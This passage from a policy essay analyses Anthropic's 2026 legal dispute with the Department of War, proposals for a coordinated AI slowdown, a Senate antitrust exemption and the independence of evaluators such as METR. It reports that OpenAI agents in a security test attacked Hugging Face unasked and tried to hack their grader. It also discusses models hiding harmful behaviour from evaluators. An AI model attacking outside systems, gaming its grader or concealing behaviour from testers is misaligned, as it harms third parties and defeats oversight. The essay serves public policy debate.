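Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the laws the Department used must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Measure | What it banned | Result in court by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | All federal use of Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out | Unlawful (California) |
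| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military | Unlawful (California) |
| Designation under a 2010 law | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Unlawful (California) |
| Exclusion under a 2018 law | Claude in the Department's systems and in contractors' work for it | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington) |

### The government's case and the two rulings

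The Department had a reasonable case for ending its contract. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether a supplier will object to it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the company's limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

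On 25 September, the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted much of this argument. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation overseas. The Department was therefore unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

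The incidents were fairly minor. The one that government lawyers cited most involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about how the military was using Claude, but Amodei confirmed before the ban that the company had no objection. Still, a military planner could reasonably prefer a supplier that never asks how its product is used.

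That is a reason to buy from someone else. The Department was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help. It doesn't explain a ban on unrelated business between private companies, and the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose one. *Notice & Comment*, a blog on administrative law, similarly points out that the Department chose the rarely used 2018 law over ordinary procurement channels.

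In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the company's rights to free speech and due process. The best evidence came from the government. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company had become a greater risk. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also just threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military, which would make little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur.

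Differences between the two laws may partly explain the different rulings. The 2010 law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit also did not have to rule on Trump's order or the ban on contractors. The judges also disagreed about the Department's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

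Lin's finding concerned Anthropic's public criticism of how the Department wanted to use AI. Neither court found that the government had punished the company for supporting AI regulation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Claude remains barred from the Department's systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors on unrelated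 work.

### What the dispute implies for AI safety law

The government did all this without an AI safety law. It used procurement laws and the president's authority over federal agencies, and threatened to use a Korean War statute. Blocking a new AI regulator would therefore not have protected Anthropic. People who oppose regulation because politicians would abuse it have to show that a new law would make abuse easier or more damaging than it already is.

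A licensing law would probably give the government more power over a company in a dispute like this one. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, but most of its customers could have kept using Claude. An agency that licensed frontier models could have stopped Anthropic from releasing its next model to anyone. Officials might not need to refuse a licence, because a company waiting for approval would have a strong reason to accept the government's terms on a military contract, or at least to avoid criticising them.

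Such an agency could also make AI less safe. In this dispute the government wanted a company to remove safeguards, whereas people usually expect regulators to require them. The same officials could refuse a licence to a developer unless it dropped restrictions it thought necessary.

The evidence that the government favoured a friend is much weaker. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the ban, and in a leaked memo to staff, Amodei claimed that the Department disliked Anthropic partly because Anthropic had not supported Trump. But Amodei was writing about a competitor, and OpenAI was an obvious replacement whatever its politics. Trump's and Hegseth's public statements, which attacked Anthropic as left-wing and mocked effective altruism, are better evidence of tribalism. The hostility continued into September, when *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic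 CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a memo against effective altruism, written by a Trump political adviser outside the White House, was circulating inside it.

Anthropic drew support from people and groups that disagree about AI regulation. Those who filed briefs for the company in Washington included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Dean Ball, who had proposed licensed private regulators partly to avoid a powerful agency. The trade groups TechNet and CCIA, which had opposed California's SB 53, also supported Anthropic. Of the outside briefs the court listed, only Thayer's supported the government.

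The dispute is thus a good argument against giving officials broad discretion over who may release a model, but a poor one against disclosure laws such as SB 53, which don't make companies wait for permission and carry only small fines. Such a law would give officials who wanted to punish a company little power they don't already have.

### Would the proposed safeguards have worked?

In June 2026, just over three months after the government tried to blacklist his company, Amodei asked Congress in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to let the government block dangerous models. He wrote that this power must come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Safety advocates have proposed several such protections, and the dispute gives some idea of how well each would work.

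**Named risks.** Amodei would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Refusing to sign a military contract is not one of them, so an order against Claude would have been much harder to defend under that limit. But the 2010 law also named a specific risk, and Michael simply asserted in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms met the definition. An official could call a model's refusal of military orders a loss of control. A law granting the power should therefore state what evidence or test result establishes each risk.

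Published standards would have helped against the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its model. The Department had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026, and under a published standard it would have had to say what had changed. Such standards would not have settled the contract dispute, because Hegseth had already published the "any lawful use" requirement and applied it to every AI supplier. A government can write a general standard knowing that only one company will fail it, so Congress would also need to limit what the standards can require.

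An independent evaluator would probably have caught the Department's worst factual error. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model after the Department installs it, and the government stopped relying on the claim. The Department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

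The Department then argued that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future model. Safety researchers take this possibility seriously, and evaluators can't fully rule it out, because a test shows only how a model behaves in the situations it covers. But the problem applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. Officials could use this uncertainty against one company unless assessors examined all companies in the same way.

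**Judicial review.** Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures against Anthropic on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued. Judges in Washington were more deferential. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April they refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the finances of "a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. Judges might give a civilian AI regulator less latitude, but the government could ask for the same deference because cyberattacks and biological weapons are also national security matters.

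Review after the event is also slow. The Washington case was still open more than eight months after Anthropic filed it, and a frontier model can be out of date in that time. A better rule would require the agency to show a company the evidence and let it respond before blocking a release. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing, and it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access had it seen the evidence earlier. The 2018 law lets officials postpone notice in an emergency. An AI law would need a similar exception, but it could make an emergency block expire after a couple of weeks unless a judge extended it.

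An independent commission, with members from both parties serving fixed terms, would have done little in this dispute, because nobody proposes letting one choose the military's suppliers. It would matter a great deal for licensing, because Hegseth could not simply order it to reject Anthropic's next model. But its independence would depend on whether a president could dismiss its members. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law allowed removal only for specific kinds of misconduct or neglect. Congress would therefore be unwise to rely on commissioners alone. If the government also had to prove its case to a judge before imposing a lasting ban, companies would have some protection even after a president had replaced the commissioners.

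## The leading laboratories' call to slow down together, 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing. His plan would let competitors decide together how fast to build advanced AI, which a cartel would also want permission to do. Sam Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would instead have let an agency decide who could build it.

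### From testing to pacing

Amodei had asked for something more conventional in June. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported disclosure laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei explained in his June essay that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could easily have required pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, had shown that the dangers were now real. He therefore proposed mandatory tests for models above a compute threshold, with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A public agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private bodies to do it, much as in Dean Ball's plan. As Axios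 reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further by making testing compulsory.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for going beyond this. The first was that since about the summer AI had been getting much better at building its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the software that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

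Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access like an employee's so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei was not proposing a halt to training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety work.

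According to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and the backlash put the company on the defensive. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the AI blogger Mowshowitz, quotes two further conditions: states should remain free to go beyond the federal law in most areas, and companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

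Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to the September essay, as Karpf reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). In July, Google had backed a Senate bill that would let AI companies coordinate on safety.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the executives who met the president. The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six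 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the promises cover internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. A company that cancelled an audit would break its word, but the Accord gives no regulator the power to fine it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

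The Accord therefore resembles Amodei's first step but lacks the second. He noted in November that it recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, but none of its reported terms limits how fast a company may improve its models.

An agreement like this can do little to keep out newcomers, because it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. The greater danger is that voluntary audits could satisfy the public while providing little supervision, as Olney hoped the railway commission would. The signatories did leave room for Congress to turn their promises into law, which would make the audits harder to abandon when they became expensive.

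### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

American antitrust law protects competition by forbidding rivals to agree on things such as price or output. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains how it could prohibit a safety agreement. If two companies promise each other to hold back their new models, a court might treat the promise as a restraint on output. That could be illegal "per se", which means the court would not weigh its benefits. Courts judge other agreements under a "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits to competition. Arguments about public safety tend to fail under either test.

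Trump's executive order, for example, asks companies for a voluntary 30-day government review before they release a frontier model. Suppose several developers would rather allow 90 days. A developer that does so alone gives its competitors a two-month head start. If they all agree to wait, none of them falls behind, but the government or a private company could sue them.

Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, testified that antitrust worries had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another company's model. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and formal advice from either agency often takes months. Companies were similarly afraid to warn each other about cyberattacks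 until the two agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop them, and Congress wrote a protection into law in 2015.

Just Security's article is advocacy, since its authors had developed an earlier version of the proposed exemption and advised the sponsors of the current one. They also admit that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Blaming the law is convenient for a company that would not have been cautious anyway, and an exemption would at least test whether the law was the obstacle. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, the group that sponsored California's safety bills, said that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

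### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill for an antitrust exemption on 23 July. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, quotes supporters including Google, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the Heritage Foundation and the America First Policy Institute. The America First Policy Institute sided with the government in its dispute with Anthropic, so its support for this bill is a small piece of evidence against tribalism.

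The senators' announcement is mostly about Chinese espionage, but the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers much more. One exemption lets companies share information and assistance concerning listed risks, which include weapons of mass destruction, the failure of critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI and dangerous self-improvement. Another lets them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. Before they do so, they must send the Justice Department a written notice that names the risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose.

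Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely with these safeguards, but they are weaker for slowdowns than for shared information. Banks's office says the bill "explicitly prohibits" price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts, yet that prohibition applies only to the exemption for sharing information. Price-fixing would presumably fail the good-faith test anyway, but market allocation might pass. Two companies could agree that one will stay out of biology and the other out of cybersecurity, argue that this reduces the risk of misuse, and each gain a field without its main competitor.

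The Justice Department must receive the notice but does not have to approve it. The bill sets no waiting period and no end date for agreements. The notice also stays secret, so a start-up that loses business because of an agreement might never learn of it.

An earlier version dealt better with harm to competition. In June Representative Bob Latta proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), under which companies would have notified the FTC as well. Either agency could have asked a court to stop conduct it found unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the Senate bill, damage to competition is not enough for companies that prove their good faith to lose their protection. The attorney general must show that the agreement would probably increase AI risks overall.

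Congress could close most of these gaps without giving up the idea. It could apply the ban on market allocation to both exemptions, require the Justice Department's approval, and publish each notice after a short delay with sensitive details removed. It could also make agreements expire after a few months unless the companies show that the danger remains.

### Would a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

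Karpf makes a charge similar to David Sacks's, though he wants AI companies to face more regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere, but calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

The objection that a coordinated slowdown would protect the leading companies has considerable support. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If nobody may advance quickly, a company that is ahead stays ahead and can spend less on its next model. In June, Amodei used the FAA as an example, but the FAA checks whether aircraft are safe. An industry-wide limit on progress is closer to what the Civil Aeronautics Board did when it shielded airlines from what one executive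 called "destructive competition". Amodei similarly gives "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" as his reason for acting.

A slowdown could hurt open models most. As with Altman's licensing plan, a regulator might forbid them at the frontier because nobody can recall them after release. Just Security explains that a company can monitor use of a closed model and block misuse but cannot do this with an open one, whose refusals users can also cheaply train away. These are real reasons for stricter treatment, but it would also benefit companies that sell access to closed models, so someone else should judge how much weight the reasons deserve.

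Whether a slowdown would preserve the leaders' positions depends on who has to slow down and what the rule limits. Meserole put foreign models four to six months behind American ones. Suppose one company is six months behind another and both normally improve at the same speed.

| Rule | What happens to the leader's six-month lead |
|---|---|
| Nobody may exceed the leader's present level | The follower catches up in 6 months |
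| Only the leader must slow to half speed | The follower catches up in 12 months |
| Everyone must slow to half speed | The follower never catches up, and needs 12 months instead of 6 to reach the leader's present level |

The capture objection is right only about the last of the three rules. Amodei's September plan refers to limits on the rate of progress for frontier companies in democratic countries, which could mean either the second rule or the third, depending on how "frontier" is defined. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by supporting a limit that applies only to models more capable than any now on sale, so that smaller companies and open-source developers could catch up at full speed.

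Slowing down would also let Chinese companies catch up, and Amodei's answer is to limit their access to advanced chips. In November he supported three bills to do this, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Chip controls would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors too, so they again serve both the company's interest and its stated concern.

### When a slowdown is a cartel

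Companies in a dangerous race and companies in a cartel can face exactly the same incentives. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down, and expect these yearly profits:

| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A $4 billion, B $4 billion | A $8 billion, B $1 billion |
| **A slows** | A $1 billion, B $8 billion | A $6 billion, B $6 billion |

If B races, A earns $4 billion by racing and only $1 billion by slowing. If B slows, A earns $8 billion by racing and $6 billion by slowing. So A races either way, and so does B, although both would earn more if both slowed. Neither can reach that outcome alone, so they need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep.

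This could describe two safety-minded laboratories or two cement companies that want to restrict supply. The two cases differ in how the agreement affects everyone else. Suppose a joint slowdown costs the public $20 billion a year in higher prices and delayed products. If it makes nobody safer, the agreement is a cartel, because the public bears that cost so that the companies can gain $4 billion between them.

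Now suppose that racing carries a 2 per cent chance each year of a disaster costing the public $5 trillion, and that slowing down halves that chance. The slowdown then saves the public an expected $50 billion a year (1 per cent of $5 trillion), or $30 billion after subtracting what the slowdown costs it. The companies still make their extra $4 billion, but that is no reason to forbid the agreement.

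The slowdown costs the public $20 billion and breaks even if it lowers the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points. If it lowers the chance by only 0.2 points, people are safer, but that safety is worth only $10 billion. A sincere agreement that reduces a real risk can therefore still cost the public more than it is worth.

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster to a tenth of a percentage point, so we have to judge a slowdown agreement by its terms. A limit on using AI to design more powerful AI inside the laboratory is less suspicious than an agreement to hold back finished products, because customers can still buy everything that exists. It also matters whether the companies spend the extra time on safety, as Amodei promises, and whether outsiders can check. Another warning sign would be if the companies tried to bind others that are nowhere near the dangerous level, since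 those others couldn't cause the disaster but could undercut a cartel.

### What Amodei's motives can tell us

Much of the argument has been about whether Amodei means what he says. A likelihood ratio measures how much evidence should change our minds. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance if the other is.

Suppose we think an executive is equally likely to want mainly to reduce risk or mainly to hold back competitors, and he then proposes a joint slowdown that would help his company. We might expect such a proposal from 80 per cent of executives who worry about risk and 60 per cent of those seeking an advantage. It is then 1.33 times as likely to come from an executive in the first group, which raises our belief that he mainly wants to reduce risk from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent.

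| What the executive does | Chance if mainly worried about risk | Chance if mainly seeking advantage | Ratio | Belief in worry, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a joint slowdown that helps his company | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| Admits evaluators whom he could later dismiss | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Holds back a profitable model for months while rivals sell theirs | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |

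The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any reasonable choice of them. We learn little from the support of someone who would profit, because we would expect it whether or not the plan was good for the public. The same applies to opponents who would lose from the plan. A venture capitalist invested in start-ups, such as Bill Gurley, who warned about capture in 2023, would probably oppose it either way.

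An expensive step that competitors have not matched is better evidence of a company's motives, because a company seeking an advantage would rarely take it. Anthropic has taken some such steps. It first gave only a limited group of partners access to Mythos Preview, which presumably cost it sales. But a wider release would also have made the model easier for competitors to distil, so the decision also protected its business. Its refusal to drop its limits on military use threatened to cost it billions of dollars in revenue. That is good evidence that its leaders will give up revenue for a principle, though the principle had nothing to do with the pace of development.

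Unilateral steps can also require less sacrifice than they seem to. Amodei describes how Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which pushes other companies to copy them, a process he calls a "race to the top". This competition may well improve the industry, but a company seeking only profit would have some reason to take the same steps.

There is also evidence against Amodei. Karpf remarks that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". This is weak evidence, because a worried executive might still want the money for safety research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes does not, and that it can be hard to tell when it had a choice. He supports much of the plan but regards Anthropic's safety standards as "woefully inadequate".

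Amodei's two conditions on federal law are better evidence of his motives than the proposal itself. A company that wanted a convenient law would ask for one that replaced state rules and protected it from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei asks Congress not to replace most state safety rules, and he rejects the protection from lawsuits entirely. Even if we were certain of his motives, though, we would not know whether the plan lowers the risk enough to justify its drawbacks.

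### Enforcing the law that exists

Some critics want the government to restrain AI companies without letting them choose the terms. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders have good intentions. He doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, and points out that banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires them to. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden and argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

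On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit like this gives other AI companies no role in writing the rules and imposes no duty on a start-up that has done nothing wrong. California's suit also followed an incident that did little damage, so it might change how companies behave before a worse one happens.

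Liability can end a race without an agreement. Suppose that either company in the earlier example expects to pay an extra $4 billion a year in damages and fines if it races. If the other company slows down, racing now earns $4 billion instead of $8 billion, which is less than the $6 billion from slowing down too. If the other company races, racing earns nothing and slowing down earns $1 billion. Each company therefore does better by slowing down whatever the other does, and neither needs an exemption from antitrust law.

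But the penalty has to be large and predictable. In the example, if the penalty were below $3 billion, a company that expected its rival to race would still be better off racing too. Courts may take years to decide what counts as reasonable care in training an AI system. Even a perfect court couldn't make a company pay more than it is worth. Amodei makes a similar argument when he says AI needs regulation as well as liability.

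Enforcement also depends on who is in office. Trump has dismissed the FTC's Democratic members, and Khan's proposals would need a commission that wanted to carry them out. State attorneys general can act without the federal government, which is one reason to resist a federal law that overrides state laws. Stronger enforcement is compatible with a narrow antitrust exemption. Prosecutors could pursue companies that cause harm while the Justice Department checked that joint delays served only to reduce risk.

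### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. According to The Next Web, they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would rise over time, and laboratories would pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

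Brockman's support is compatible with his donations to Leading the Future, because the proposal is for an agreement between laboratories, which an executive can prefer to a law.

A ceiling on ability is better for competition than a limit on speed, because companies below the ceiling can catch up with those that have reached it. But if the leading companies decide whether to raise the ceiling by judging each other's safeguards, they could approve their own and find fault with a newcomer's. Someone else would have to make that decision, under a standard that every company could read in advance.

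The companies also need something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He thought using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. A model could then become much more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed.

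Kaplan's objection is sound if training by reward can add dangerous abilities that the measure misses. But it comes from a company that would be subject to the limit, and any measure will favour some developers over others. A company that relies more on predicting text would reach a perplexity limit sooner than one that relies on rewards, so neither should choose the measure alone. Anthropic published its figures, which let smaller developers and outside researchers check them. They could not do so if the companies exchanged the numbers only in the secret notices that the Senate bill allows.

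## METR and the independence of outside evaluators, 2026

Many proposals for AI safety law need outsiders to check AI companies' claims. SB 1047 would have required outside auditors, Dean Ball's plan relies on private certifiers, and Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wants inside every frontier developer. If companies captured these evaluators, the public would see regular inspections that changed very little, a form of weakening capture.

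METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are likely to lose control of them. It measures what models can do on their own, reviews companies' risk reports and investigates incidents. According to its *Updates*, METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. It has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

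### Money, computing credit and access

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Companies charge customers by the token, so providing free tokens amounts to donating computing.

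METR has tightened its rules on donors. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half its funding. According to *Why donate?*, METR now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any that remain in the relevant report.

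In October 2026 METR gained much closer access to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition, but its team depends on Anthropic operationally because it needs the company's desks, computers and permission to do its work.

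Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture, and admitted when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### The case against METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that it is not. Gyges starts from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would fail the same test.

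The financial ties are less direct. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded the centre where METR began. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation, in some of its early work, and he is now at Anthropic. METR seems to have mostly stopped relying on the foundation, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funds. Gyges suspects that the foundation always meant the money for METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total, so METR could probably manage without it.

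METR's ban on donations from company employees does not cover investors in those companies. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it, and the fund's best-known backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has told reporters it has about 35. METR's website names 25 technical staff, which is more than Gyges jokingly suggests but still very few to evaluate several companies. A bigger team would not be enough by itself. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, and they did not stop traders in London from losing more than $6 billion.

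Gyges's most serious point is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, which gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers, and accuses METR of going along with Amodei's misleading comparison to bank supervisors.

METR had already described its role more modestly in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which said it had not intended to claim that it audited anyone or provided "meaningful oversight". The post added that any larger role would depend partly on whether governments mandated access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, and researchers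 have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

Independence matters more in AI evaluation than in accounting. An accountant can test a company's books against published rules, and another accountant can repeat the test. An AI evaluator has to rely much more on judgement, which friendship or the hope of a job can influence without anyone noticing.

### Arthur Andersen and the next job

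Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron. Enron hid enormous debts until it went bankrupt in 2001. In 2000, it paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, and it had hired many of Andersen's staff. Andersen risked losing one of its best clients if it audited Enron honestly. Andersen also had a valuable reputation to protect, but that did not make it careful enough, and it lost its reputation and nearly all its business.

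The comparison fits Accenture better than METR, which has no fee to lose. Accenture is paid to evaluate Anthropic and is also the company's partner in bringing its model, Claude, to large businesses.

The comparison does apply to METR's staff, who might want to work for Anthropic later. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. METR's *Careers* says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies, so a fifth is probably too low for METR. But shares in a fast-growing company can be worth far more than a base salary, and METR can't offer its staff shares in the companies they evaluate. Barnes has said that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit.

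Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found a case that fits Karpf's worry. An evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this but answered "No" to a checklist question about whether any evaluator was simultaneously working for the company. The checklist is part of AEF-1, an independence standard that METR helped write. The answer was accurate, but the question does not cover job offers, recent jobs or past consulting.

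Joe Bak-Coleman gives other examples. A researcher left OpenAI for METR and was credited on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire.

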